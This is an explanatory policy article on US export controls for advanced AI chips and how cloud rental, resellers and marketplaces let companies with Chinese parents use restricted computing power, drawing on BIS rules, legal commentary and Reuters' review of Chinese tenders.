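# Resold cloud capacity and AI chip export licences: how approved buyers pass computing power to restricted users

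## Chips, cloud rental and export licences: what the reader needs first

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these restrictions as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR set out which goods, software and technology need a licence, and for which destinations, users and uses. In October 2023 BIS extended the chip rules to companies abroad, so a firm in Singapore, for example, needed a licence if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain, had its headquarters in China.

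Until November 2026, the export rules contained little about who could use the computing power of chips that someone else had lawfully bought, and a rental trade grew as a result. Companies that were free to own the chips installed them in data centres outside China and rented out the capacity, sometimes through resellers, to companies that could not buy the chips, most of which were Chinese.

### Why the chips can be in one country and the user in another

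An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Training a big model takes more of these operations than any single chip can supply in a reasonable time. Suppose a training run needs 10^25 arithmetic operations. The data sheet for the H100, a data-centre chip from the American designer NVIDIA, lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format common in training, and half that without "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. If each H100 sustains 40 per cent of the lower figure, the run would take about 800 years on one chip and about 29 days on ten thousand.

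Memory is a separate limit, because an H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The parameters alone therefore fill 25 chips, and the working data of training needs several times as much again. The chips have to split the model between them and constantly exchange intermediate results, so a thousand chips scattered across a thousand offices would be close to useless for training a model this large. Inside a server, H100s exchange data over links that carry 900 gigabytes a second, and a fast network connects the servers.

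Almost none of this traffic has to reach the tenant, the company that rents the capacity. The tenant uploads its data and code, starts the run, watches the progress figures and downloads the result. The trillion-parameter model takes less than half an hour to copy over an ordinary 10-gigabit line. A delay of a fifth of a second between Shanghai and a data centre in Malaysia makes no difference to a job that lasts a month. This is remote access, which means using the computing power of chips in someone else's data centre without receiving the chips.

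Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, judges remote access more than sufficient for training frontier models and for intelligence analysis, but not for uses such as autonomous weapons, which need the chip on site. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan considers this enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is true of the very largest training runs, but the number of chips needed depends heavily on the model. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, they had roughly the computing power of 5,200 H100s and could finish the illustrative run above in about eight weeks.

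### Exports, re-exports, transfers and licences

The EAR regulate three kinds of event, each defined by BIS. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. Many goods made abroad with American technology also count as controlled items, so shipping H100s from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia is a re-export even if the chips never enter the United States. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, such as when a Malaysian owner sells its servers to another firm in Malaysia.

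A licence is permission from BIS for one of these events or for another regulated activity. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may go ahead without a licence unless the regulations require one. Whether they do depends on the item, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

Logging in to a server doesn't fit comfortably under any of the three definitions, because the tenant receives no chip. BIS long took that view. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its earlier advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the EAR, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. However, the definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in end use, which can happen without the chip moving. In November 2026 BIS relied on this to require licences for some rentals.

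Export controls are even harder to apply to chips inside the United States. Tan points out that a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even when the company is a subsidiary of a foreign parent.

### Measuring a chip

BIS decides which chips to control partly by total processing performance, or TPP. National Law Review (2026) gives the formula in words: twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. With the rate in trillions per second, that is

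TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate rate × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. Chip makers count it as two operations, so the "2 × rate" part of the formula is the speed on the data sheet. For the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations a second with sparsity, which implies half that, 1,979 trillion, without it. The TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, which matches the figure in National Law Review. The 16-bit speed gives the same TPP because the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

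"Aggregate TPP" is the combined TPP of a group of chips. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000, above the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule starts to apply. The newer B300 has a TPP of about 54,000, so about 293 of them would match the thousand H100s.

TPP is a peak rate and a crude guide to what a chip can do in practice. The H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, has the same TPP. TPP also doesn't measure the amount of work done. A tenant who rents a thousand chips for a weekend has access to the same aggregate TPP as one who rents them for five years.

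### One batch of 1,000 chips

The following chain is invented, but each link is an ordinary commercial arrangement. In spring 2024 an American chip designer sells 1,000 H100s to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds them into 125 servers of eight chips each. An investment company in Singapore buys the servers. It has no building for them, so it rents space, power and cooling from a data-centre host in Malaysia, which is called co-location. It then leases the servers to a "neocloud", a cloud operator that specialises in renting out AI chips. The neocloud sells a year's use of all 1,000 chips to a reseller in Japan, which resells it to the tenant, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is an AI developer in Shanghai.

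| Party | Holds title | Has physical control | Can log in | Knows the tenant's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Until it sells to the server maker | Until shipment | No | No |
| Server maker | Until it sells to the owner | Until delivery | For testing, and later only under a support contract | No |
| Owner | Yes | Only through the host | Not while the lease runs | Only if the lease obliges the operator to report it |
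| Data-centre host | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cloud operator | No | No | Yes, as administrator | Only if it asks the reseller |
| Reseller | No | No | Yes, within the block it has rented | Yes |
| Tenant | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The companies at the top of the table make the sale that the export rules govern, but they are several contracts away from the reseller, the only party besides the tenant that knows the tenant's name. The reseller may never have seen the building, and the host, which can unplug the servers, doesn't know whose model is running on them. Real chains are often shorter. A large American cloud company may own the chips and the building, run the software and deal with the tenant directly, in which case it holds nearly all the information in the table. When separate firms fill these roles, the companies at the top learn the tenant's name only if every contract along the chain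 requires it to be passed on.

Even the customer's name may not be enough to identify its owner. The reseller's customer is a Singapore company with a Singapore address on its invoices. To learn that the parent is in Shanghai, the reseller needs "know your customer" (KYC) checks that cover ownership, and Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can hide the real owner. Another possible check is to monitor what the customer does. Cloud providers have the technical means to do this but generally say that they don't, partly for privacy.

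What each party knows also matters legally, because many duties under the EAR arise only with "knowledge". BIS defines this to include awareness of a high probability that a circumstance exists or will occur. An investigator may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. A server maker with no reason for suspicion lacks knowledge, but one that received an email describing the Shanghai customer's plans and chose not to open the attachment probably has it.

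### Who counts as an approved buyer

Sometimes an "approved" buyer is one that an official has cleared. In those cases, the seller applied to BIS, and BIS issued a licence for the transaction, perhaps with conditions on where the chips may go and who may use them.

In many of the documented rental cases, though, no official reviewed the purchase, because it needed no licence. The Singaporean owner in the invented chain is such a buyer. The chip rules of 2023 required licences for destinations in certain country groups, above all Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Japan were outside those groups. BIS published a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025 but never enforced it. INF Tech's chips were in Indonesia. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, obtained access to 15,000 B200 chips through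 a $1.2 billion deal with a cloud provider in Japan, according to Tan. Indonesia joined the list of destinations needing a licence only in November 2026, along with Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that buyers with an American parent remain outside the new requirement if the supplier reports to BIS.

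A buyer may also be covered by a licence exception, a standing permission for transactions that would otherwise need a licence, provided the transactions meet stated conditions. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) describes one such exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, which allows specified items to go to certain countries outside D:5 without notice to BIS. A named company can also receive a similar standing authorisation. BIS offered one to data-centre operators for a time, as "validated end users", and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) records its removal in November 2026.

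BIS keeps a file on each export licence and can attach conditions to it. A purchase that needs no licence may have neither a file nor conditions, and the buyer then has no promise about future tenants to break. A place in a chip maker's partner programme is a commercial status and authorises nothing under the EAR, though the press sometimes confuses it with export approval.

### Rental, breach and smuggling

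Suppose the 1,000 chips stay in Malaysia and the tenant uses them over the network. This is lawful rental if the sale needed no licence and no other rule forbade the use. In May 2026, Tan described such arrangements as perfectly legal under the law at the time, even where the data centre was in the United States.

Now suppose the owner had needed a licence, and BIS had granted it on condition that no company with a Chinese parent use the chips. If the same tenant logs in to the same servers, that use breaches the licence condition and breaks the law, even though the chips have not moved. To prove the breach, an investigator needs the text of the licence and evidence of who the tenant was. BIS could impose such conditions but rarely did in the early years. Tan reports that under the Biden administration it chose not to impose specific, enforceable requirements on remote use.

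Smugglers send the chips themselves to China, inside servers, usually with papers that name another destination or user. Diversion is the wider term for any movement of chips to a place or user that the export rules do not permit. The evidence for it is physical, and BIS can check for it abroad after a shipment. An inspector who finds all 125 servers in the Malaysian hall, with the right serial numbers, has good reason to think that nobody smuggled them, but the check gives no information about the tenant.

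Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips as the controls on China tightened. National Law Review attributes this mainly to data centres built to serve Chinese customers. It also considers some diversion probable, though it questions why anyone would smuggle chips when renting them appeared to be legal. Import totals don't distinguish chips installed in those data centres from chips that were diverted.

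Whether a rental was lawful depends on its date as well as its terms. Since 19 November 2026, large rentals to companies with Chinese parents have required a licence. BIS also maintains that some earlier deals needed one under the older rule against supplying chips "for an entity" based in China. Holland & Knight report that BIS now reads that rule as covering any such company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. On that reading, the invented sale of 2024 could have been unlawful if the 1,000 chips made up the whole data centre and the seller knew of the plan. Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice that computing capacity was a service outside the EAR. A rental from before November 2026 is therefore best described as lawful as the rules were understood at the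 time, though that dispute is still open.

### Arbitrage

In finance, arbitrage means buying something in one market and selling it for more in another. In this trade it means profiting from the gap between who may buy a chip and who may use it. Suppose, with invented prices, that the owner's full cost is $1.50 per chip-hour, an ordinary customer would pay $2.00, and the Shanghai company, which cannot buy H100s itself, will pay $2.40. The first 50 cents above cost is a cloud business's normal margin. The other 40 cents is a premium created by the export rules, and over a year on 1,000 chips it comes to about $3.5 million for the owner, operator and reseller to divide. The premium could be zero in a market with plenty of sellers, but the owner would still gain from the rules because the customer might otherwise have bought chips directly.

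The word describes where the money comes from. It applies to a fully documented lease as well as a concealed one, so none of this implies that anyone broke the law.

Renting chips gives a tenant less control than owning them. The operator can close the tenant's account, and a government with authority over the operator may be able to demand the operator's records. Long contracts narrow the difference. Much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who, according to Tan, have reserved it for five to seven years, which is most or all of an AI chip's useful life.

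## October 2022 to 2024: the first chip rules, and the resellers who rented out what could not be sold

BIS issued the first chip rule on 7 October 2022 to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. The rule controlled goods, requiring companies to get a licence before shipping certain chips, or computers containing them, to China or transferring them within the country. It also covered Hong Kong and, from 17 January 2023, Macau. BIS expected about 1,600 extra licence applications a year and planned to review most of them under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses a licence unless the applicant gives it a good reason not to.

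The rule covered a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, was at least 4,800. BIS gave the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, since 300 × 16 = 4,800. BIS later renamed this measure TPP. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions, and its successor, the H100, met them easily.

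Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so BIS also asserted authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American software or technology, if the seller knew they were going to China. Suppliers also needed a licence for chips meant for a "supercomputer" in China, which BIS defined as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s in a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high would qualify. BIS also required licences for more kinds of foreign-made goods sent to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including iFlytek, a voice-recognition company, and a Beijing company in the group of SenseTime, which makes face-recognition software.

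All these controls depended on where the chips were going or which organisation would receive them. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still buy A100s for a data centre there, as long as the subsidiary itself was not on the Entity List.

### The 2023 rule and the words "for an entity"

Chinese companies used that opening. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the rule in October 2023 and cited "credible open source reporting" that these companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and were using and running data centres outside China. The revision took effect on 17 November 2023.

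BIS dropped the condition about link speed, which a chip designer could avoid by slowing the links. Under the 2022 rule, an H100 with links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second would have fallen outside the control, though it could compute just as fast. Now a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the control. BIS also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre was high enough, to stop people from getting round the limit by combining more, smaller chips. Somewhat weaker data-centre chips could still go to China if the exporter notified BIS and BIS raised no objection within 25 days.

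The licence requirement for the strongest chips now applied to many more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because BIS feared that chips might pass through them to China. BIS would normally approve a sale to a newly added country unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

For the rental trade, the most important change was a new paragraph covering the rest of the world, including Malaysia, Singapore and Japan. Under it, a seller needs a licence to send controlled chips to any of these countries if it knows, at the time of shipment, that they are "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's example in the regulation is a Chinese cloud or data-server provider located abroad. The paragraph therefore stopped a Chinese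 cloud company from filling a data centre in Malaysia with its own H100s without a licence. It was much less clear whether the paragraph stopped a Singaporean company from filling the same data centre and renting it to the Chinese company.

The answer depends on what "for" means. On a narrow reading, chips are for the company that receives them. The example fits this reading, since a cloud provider that sets up its own servers does receive the chips. When BIS published the rule, it also requested comments on what further regulation might be warranted for cloud providers' customers, which would have been odd if the new paragraph already covered them. BIS also added five new "red flags", the warning signs that a careful exporter should look for, and none of them concerned a data centre's tenants.

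On a broad reading, chips that an owner buys to fill a Chinese tenant's order are for that tenant. This is a natural use of the word, and it fits BIS's stated aim of preventing Chinese companies from continuing to train AI models on servers abroad. In the related provision on foreign-made chips, BIS listed the "end-user" alongside the purchaser and the consignee as a party whose headquarters location matters. WilmerHale describes the status of such indirect access before November 2026 as "less settled" than that of direct sales. The narrow reading fits the 2023 documents better, though BIS adopted a version of the broad reading in 2026.

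### Computing power as a service

Cloud companies could also point to official advice that was much older than the chip rules. In October 2008 BIS received a letter asking how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing, where customers run programs over the internet on someone else's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that providing computational capacity is a service outside the EAR, so the provider was "not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer".

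The advice had limits. A provider that sends its customer controlled software, unpublished manuals or technical help is exporting those things. An American provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, because a separate rule covers services as well as goods. It may also need a licence under Treasury sanctions. BIS based its answer on the facts in the letter, including the statement that a provider could not see what its customers were running, and warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

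Another question in the letter, which resembled the later dispute over AI chips, was whether limits on who could use exported computers still applied once the computers were part of a cloud. At the time, exporters could ship some computers under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. BIS answered that the bar still applied in principle, even though the cloud service itself was outside the EAR. It made an exception for clouds that spread their work over so many machines that nobody could tell which ones a user was on.

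BIS had thus accepted by 2009 that a condition on hardware could still apply once the hardware was in a data centre, and could restrict remote users. It waived the condition for a technical reason that fits AI clusters badly, because a tenant who reserves 125 particular servers for a year is easy to match to those machines.

A later BIS opinion addressed online shops whose customers use software on the seller's servers without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). In a legal commentary, DeButts (2014) counted this as the third opinion in a series and considered the guidance complete, since providers now knew how to serve foreign customers from the cloud without needing an export licence. Cloud companies and their lawyers had been working on that basis for years when the chip rules arrived.

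### Why a check on the buyer missed the user

Together, the 2023 rule and the 2009 advice meant that nobody ever had to establish who the tenant was. For example, in the previous section's invented chain of 1,000 H100s, the seller could ship the servers in April 2024, the data centre could switch them on in July, and the Shanghai developer's Singapore subsidiary could sign its rental contract in September.

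In April, the seller must establish what the chips are, where they are going, who will receive them and where that company's ultimate parent is headquartered. The chips are H100s, the destination is Malaysia, and the buyer is an investment company with no parent outside Singapore, so the sale needs no licence. The rules consider what the seller knows on the date of shipment, and in April the buyer has no tenant.

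In July, the owner leases the servers to the neocloud. The lease may count as an in-country transfer because the servers have a new user, but the neocloud has no Chinese parent either, so the lease needs no licence.

In September, the tenant receives a login. According to the 2009 advice, this is a service, and neither the neocloud nor the reseller in Japan has to ask where the customer comes from. If the reseller asks anyway and learns that the customer is from Shanghai, it does not have to turn the customer away under the EAR as companies then understood them.

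A more careful check in April would have made no difference. The Singaporean owner was an honest company buying chips for a real data centre, so an investigator who examined its shareholders, bank accounts and premises would have found everything in order. The seller asked about the buyer, but the buyer's identity did not show who would be using the chips five months later.

A seller who knew in April that the owner had promised the whole hall to a Chinese tenant, however, had to decide what "for an entity" meant. If BIS had licensed the sale, it could have forbidden Chinese tenants as a condition. The supercomputer control did not cover a hall of 1,500 H100s in Malaysia, even if every user was in Shanghai, because it applied only to machines in or bound for China (and, from 2023, Macau and the other D:5 countries).

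BIS had noticed the problem, and in the 2023 rule it asked cloud providers how they would recognise a customer developing a large AI model with dangerous capabilities, and whether they could comply with further regulation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, advised against controlling the sale of American cloud services to Chinese customers. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* argued that BIS had already dealt with the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad. It also called the number of Chinese customers seeking controlled chips through American clouds "likely minimal" as long as China's computing hardware was not far behind the rest of the world's.

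That judgement was reasonable for 2023, but the same rule was undermining the condition it depended on. By removing the link-speed test, BIS cut China off from chips that had nearly matched the controlled ones, and each new generation of Nvidia hardware would widen the gap and make renting more attractive. The Chinese companies that the headquarters test shut out still needed computing power, and they could rent it in someone else's data centre, as Tencent later did in Japan. In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify some of their customers, but it had not finished that rule when the best early evidence on renting appeared in August.

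### The first reports of renting

Journalists had described the trade by 2023. *Restricted Chips Slip Through*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarises a *Financial Times* account of several Chinese companies that had kept access to restricted chips. The companies' methods differed in ways that matter legally.

AI-Galaxy, a cloud company in Shanghai, had bought its chips before the 2022 rule and charged $10 an hour to use eight A100s, or $1.25 per chip. The purchase was lawful at the time, and the later rule did not require anyone to give up chips already in China. Several iFlytek employees told the newspaper that their company paid others for access to A100s. iFlytek had been on the Entity List since 2019, so suppliers could not send it controlled goods without a licence, but under the 2009 advice, using a computer over a network did not count as supplying goods.

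SenseTime bought hardware rather than renting it, using subsidiaries that its Entity List restrictions did not cover. It said that it complied with international trade standards. Whether it did depends on the date of each purchase and where the chips went, because from October 2022 a subsidiary in China needed a licence for A100s even if it was not on the Entity List.

In the same account, an employee of an unnamed American company says that the company offered A100s to Chinese firms over the cloud, and that its lawyers saw nothing in the export controls to prevent this. An executive at a cloud provider in Shenzhen reported that many customers approached the provider through shell companies. Even if renting was lawful, some customers may have worried that a cautious provider would turn away a listed company, or that the law would change. As a result, even a provider that dealt directly with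 its customers might not know who they were.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, access to Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Chinese customers could also use a large number of smaller specialist providers, some American and many European or Asian. The report is good evidence that the capacity was on offer, but weaker evidence of how much of it Chinese customers took.

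A second report by The Information, which TweakTown's *Loophole* summarises, cited unnamed sources who said ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia's best AI chips from the American cloud company Oracle and using them in the United States. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, was reportedly making similar arrangements with other providers. Since nobody exported these chips, the 2023 rule on Chinese parents did not apply to Oracle's own purchases of them.

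Two small American cloud companies told The Information that they had refused to rent out H100s in such cases because it seemed to go against the spirit of the controls. They evidently did not think the law required them to refuse. A provider that refuses voluntarily loses a customer, who can with little difficulty go to a competitor that takes a different view.

### What Reuters found in Chinese tenders

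All these accounts depend heavily on unnamed sources. The first systematic documentary evidence came on 23 August 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024). Reuters reviewed more than 50 tender documents posted over the previous year on open Chinese databases and found that at least 11 state-linked organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of the 11 named Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The table follows the details in Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud for access*.

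| Organisation | What it sought | Price in yuan | Chinese supplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS servers with A100s and H100s | 200,000 | Yunda Technology | Bought |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | Xiamen Hanwei Software | Bought; AWS denies that it used restricted chips |
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for its own language model | 184,000 | Not given | The lab says that it did not buy |
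| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | Overseas AWS account, to use the AI model Claude 3 | 600,000 | Not given | Bought |
| Changan Automobile | OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| Sichuan University | OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud | Not given | Xuedong Technology | Supplied |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | Supplier fulfilled the tender |
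| Southern University of Science and Technology | Four months on one server with eight A100s | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing | Bought |
| Tsinghua University | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 | Beijing Parallel Technology | Contract awarded |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | Not given | Not given | Unknown |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year cloud account with A100s | Not given | Inner Mongolia Tongfang | Contract awarded |

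Three of the 11 organisations wanted AI models, which raise a different question from access to chips. Five others wanted A100s but named no cloud provider. Reuters could not identify the provider behind the largest order, the 4,000 chips for USTC. These A100s could have been in a foreign data centre, but they could equally have been chips that a Chinese company had bought before October 2022. The Southern University of Science and Technology paid the equivalent of about $9.40 an hour for its eight-chip server, close to the $10 that AI-Galaxy charged in Shanghai for such chips. The similar price is weak evidence of where the server was, but it suggests that buyers did not need to look abroad for one.

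That leaves three organisations that named AWS and wanted computing power. Zhejiang Lab says it never made the purchase. The Fujian college's tender mentions clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, but at AI-Galaxy's rate its price of 85,000 yuan would rent such a cluster for less than two and a half hours. AWS said that most of the money went on skills training and that the small part spent on cloud services involved no restricted chips. Shenzhen University's is the only case in which the documents show a purchase of restricted chips from a named American cloud that nobody has disputed.

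The sums were also small. The six prices that Reuters reported total about $250,000, including the purchase that Zhejiang Lab says it abandoned. The USTC order has no published price but was much larger. At $1.25 per chip-hour, its 4,000 A100s would cost $120,000 a day, so its cost would exceed the six published prices combined in a little over two days.

A search of this kind is likely to miss the biggest customers, because private companies such as ByteDance, unlike universities, state laboratories and state companies, generally do not publish tenders. A tender may also record a plan that the organisation later drops. The reporters searched for American technology, so their count of 11 organisations in more than 50 documents cannot be used as a rate for Chinese institutions in general. The study does show that Chinese public bodies openly asked for restricted chips by name and that Chinese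 suppliers competed to provide them, apparently without either seeing a need to hide it.

The purchases raised few questions under the Entity List either. BIS added USTC to the list in May 2024, the month after the Hefei company's award. The listing restricted the supply of goods, software and technology to the university, but according to the 2009 advice it did not cover computing power. At the Southern University of Science and Technology, the mechanical engineering department was on BIS's Unverified List, which obliges suppliers to take extra steps, but the computer science department bought the server time.

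### Shenzhen University's AWS account

Shenzhen University published its tender in March 2024. It spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to servers with A100 and H100 chips, for an unspecified project. Yunda Technology, a Chinese company, supplied the account. At AI-Galaxy's price, the money would have rented eight A100s for almost four months, or for less time if AWS and Yunda charged more. This is roughly a thousandth of the computing needed for the illustrative training run in the previous section, which would be useful for a research group but far too little to train a large model.

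Each of the four parties in the chain could see the one next to it. Nvidia, or a server maker using its chips, sold to AWS. No export took place if the servers were in the United States, and even if they were abroad, the recipient was an American company. AWS's customer was the account holder, Yunda. Yunda's client was the university, and Yunda knew exactly what the university wanted because the university had described it in a public document.

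Baptista and colleagues write that the four organisations naming AWS reached it through Chinese intermediaries, but they do not report whose name was on Shenzhen University's account. Two arrangements are common. In one, the intermediary opens the account, pays the bills and passes the login to its client, so AWS would see Yunda and learn about the university only if Yunda mentioned it. In the other, the client holds the account and the intermediary handles the billing, so AWS would see both. The phrase "an AWS account" in the reporting fits either arrangement. The first seems somewhat more likely because Reuters describes the access as indirect, but the published facts do not settle the question.

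Buying through Yunda rather than directly from AWS made little legal difference. Yunda was also Chinese, so AWS would have had a Chinese customer either way, and in 2024 it had no general duty under the EAR to refuse such a customer or to ask who was behind it. AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable laws, and Reuters reported that providing such access did not violate American rules, so Yunda did not trick AWS into doing something forbidden. Two former Amazon executives said the company had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients in China and abroad. The university may have used Yunda for ordinary reasons, such as paying in yuan and receiving a Chinese invoice.

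In another of the Reuters cases, the user's identity mattered because of a private contract. The National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA, which helps Chinese companies design chips, spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas AWS account to use Claude 3. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, did not allow customers in China to use the model, and AWS said its customers had to accept Anthropic's terms. An account registered abroad through a third party could get around that restriction if nobody checked who was using it. At this point, Anthropic's terms of service were stricter about where a user was than the export rules were about who used a chip.

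After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added notes to dozens of Chinese-language posts to explain that some services were not available in its China regions, and removed several promotional posts. It did not explain why.

### Direct rental, resellers and marketplaces

The early cases fall into two forms of rental. Online marketplaces, a third form, operated alongside them. The three forms differ mainly in how many companies stand between the chips' owner and the user, and in who can ask questions.

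ByteDance's reported arrangement with Oracle was a direct rental, in which the customer signs a contract with the cloud company. The cloud company usually knows the customer's name, size and general business, because a company that wants thousands of chips for months has to negotiate for them. If BIS had required a list of large Chinese customers in 2024, the big American cloud companies could have produced most of it from their own records.

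A reseller between the cloud and the tenant splits those records. Sometimes the reseller only arranges an account, as Yunda did. In other cases it rents a block of capacity and sells it under its own brand, or a cloud company that has promised more chips than it owns subcontracts part of the order to a competitor. In the last two cases, the customer and the owner of the servers may not know who the other is. The USTC tender looks like this from outside, because the documents name the Hefei company that fulfilled it but not the cloud provider, if there was a separate one.

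Resale makes commercial sense. A local reseller speaks the customer's language, extends credit, and divides a large block of chips into pieces that small customers can afford. A cloud company with idle servers gains a customer it would never have found. But resale also makes identity checks much less useful. Even if each seller checks its own customer thoroughly, the cloud company that owns the chips may know only the first reseller's name. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 rule required resellers to pass their customers' names up the chain.

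Marketplaces automate the division. On a site such as Vast.ai, owners of spare graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that includes Nvidia's AI accelerators) rent them to strangers by the hour. The owner installs the marketplace's software, which tests the machine and lists its chips, memory, location and price. A renter opens an account, deposits money and picks a machine. The software then runs the renter's program in a sealed-off part of the owner's computer, meters the time, and pays the owner after deducting a commission, so the owner and renter don't need to communicate.

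The owner might be a neocloud with unused servers, a university or a private person, and it sees just a running program and a payment. Only the marketplace can know who the renter is, and how much it knows depends on what it requires to open an account. A bank card gives it a name and a country, although the name may be an intermediary's. If it accepts cryptocurrency and asks only for an email address, it may have neither.

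None of the Reuters tenders names a marketplace as the supplier, and the reports about iFlytek and ByteDance do not mention one. A marketplace would be of limited use to a large tenant anyway. It can easily supply one server with eight A100s, which is what the Southern University of Science and Technology rented, enough to adapt a small model or run a finished one. But it can't turn a hundred such servers in a hundred buildings into a cluster for training a large model. A developer that needs thousands of chips working together has to find someone with a suitable data centre and sign a contract, so at least one company will have dealt with the developer or its reseller by name.

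## January 2024 to May 2025: the attempt to license data-centre operators, and its withdrawal

In January 2024, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to collect the tenant's name, which someone in a rental chain nearly always knows. In October 2024, it created a programme for approving data-centre operators in advance. In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system based largely on approved operators. The Trump administration abandoned that system in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

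### The proposal to identify cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) under the president's emergency economic powers, not as an export control. The proposal also rested on two executive orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers who rent American servers and one from October 2023 about AI. Hackers can rent a server, attack from it and quickly move to another, and a foreign reseller who rents them the server may keep no record of who they were. BIS therefore proposed customer checks. It also proposed reports on customers who train large AI models, because such models might help automate cyberattacks.

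The proposal covered American companies that sell or resell "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing power, storage or networking on which customers run their own software. BIS estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 companies, or as many as 1,837 if every American telecommunications reseller also resold cloud capacity. The proposal excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as commenters on an earlier notice had urged. An American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore have rented out its own H100s without identifying its customers.

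Each provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it logged in from. If the customer was foreign, the provider would also have had to verify its identity and that of its "beneficial owners", the individuals who held at least 25 per cent of it or exercised "substantial control". The test in the chip rules instead depends on where the ultimate parent company is headquartered. The two tests would usually give the same country, but a subsidiary of a company with thousands of shareholders may have no 25 per cent owner, and BIS was still asking for comments on what "substantial control" meant.

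Commenters had told BIS that providers collected no uniform set of data, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. BIS estimated that the new checks would take about 20 minutes and cost $39 per account. It also assumed that each provider would need to check only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, which looks far too low for a company the size of Amazon.

BIS made providers responsible for their foreign resellers. A provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent identification programme, and had to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller did not. If BIS asked for a copy of the reseller's procedures, the provider had to hand it over within 10 days. But the customers' names would ordinarily have stayed with the reseller.

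Under these requirements, if Yunda was reselling the AWS account to Shenzhen University, it would have had to verify the university's identity and keep the records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use. AWS would have had to make sure Yunda had procedures for this, but would not automatically have learned that the customer was a university in Shenzhen. An American investigator would have known whom to ask for the records, but they would probably have been in China, where an American subpoena has little force.

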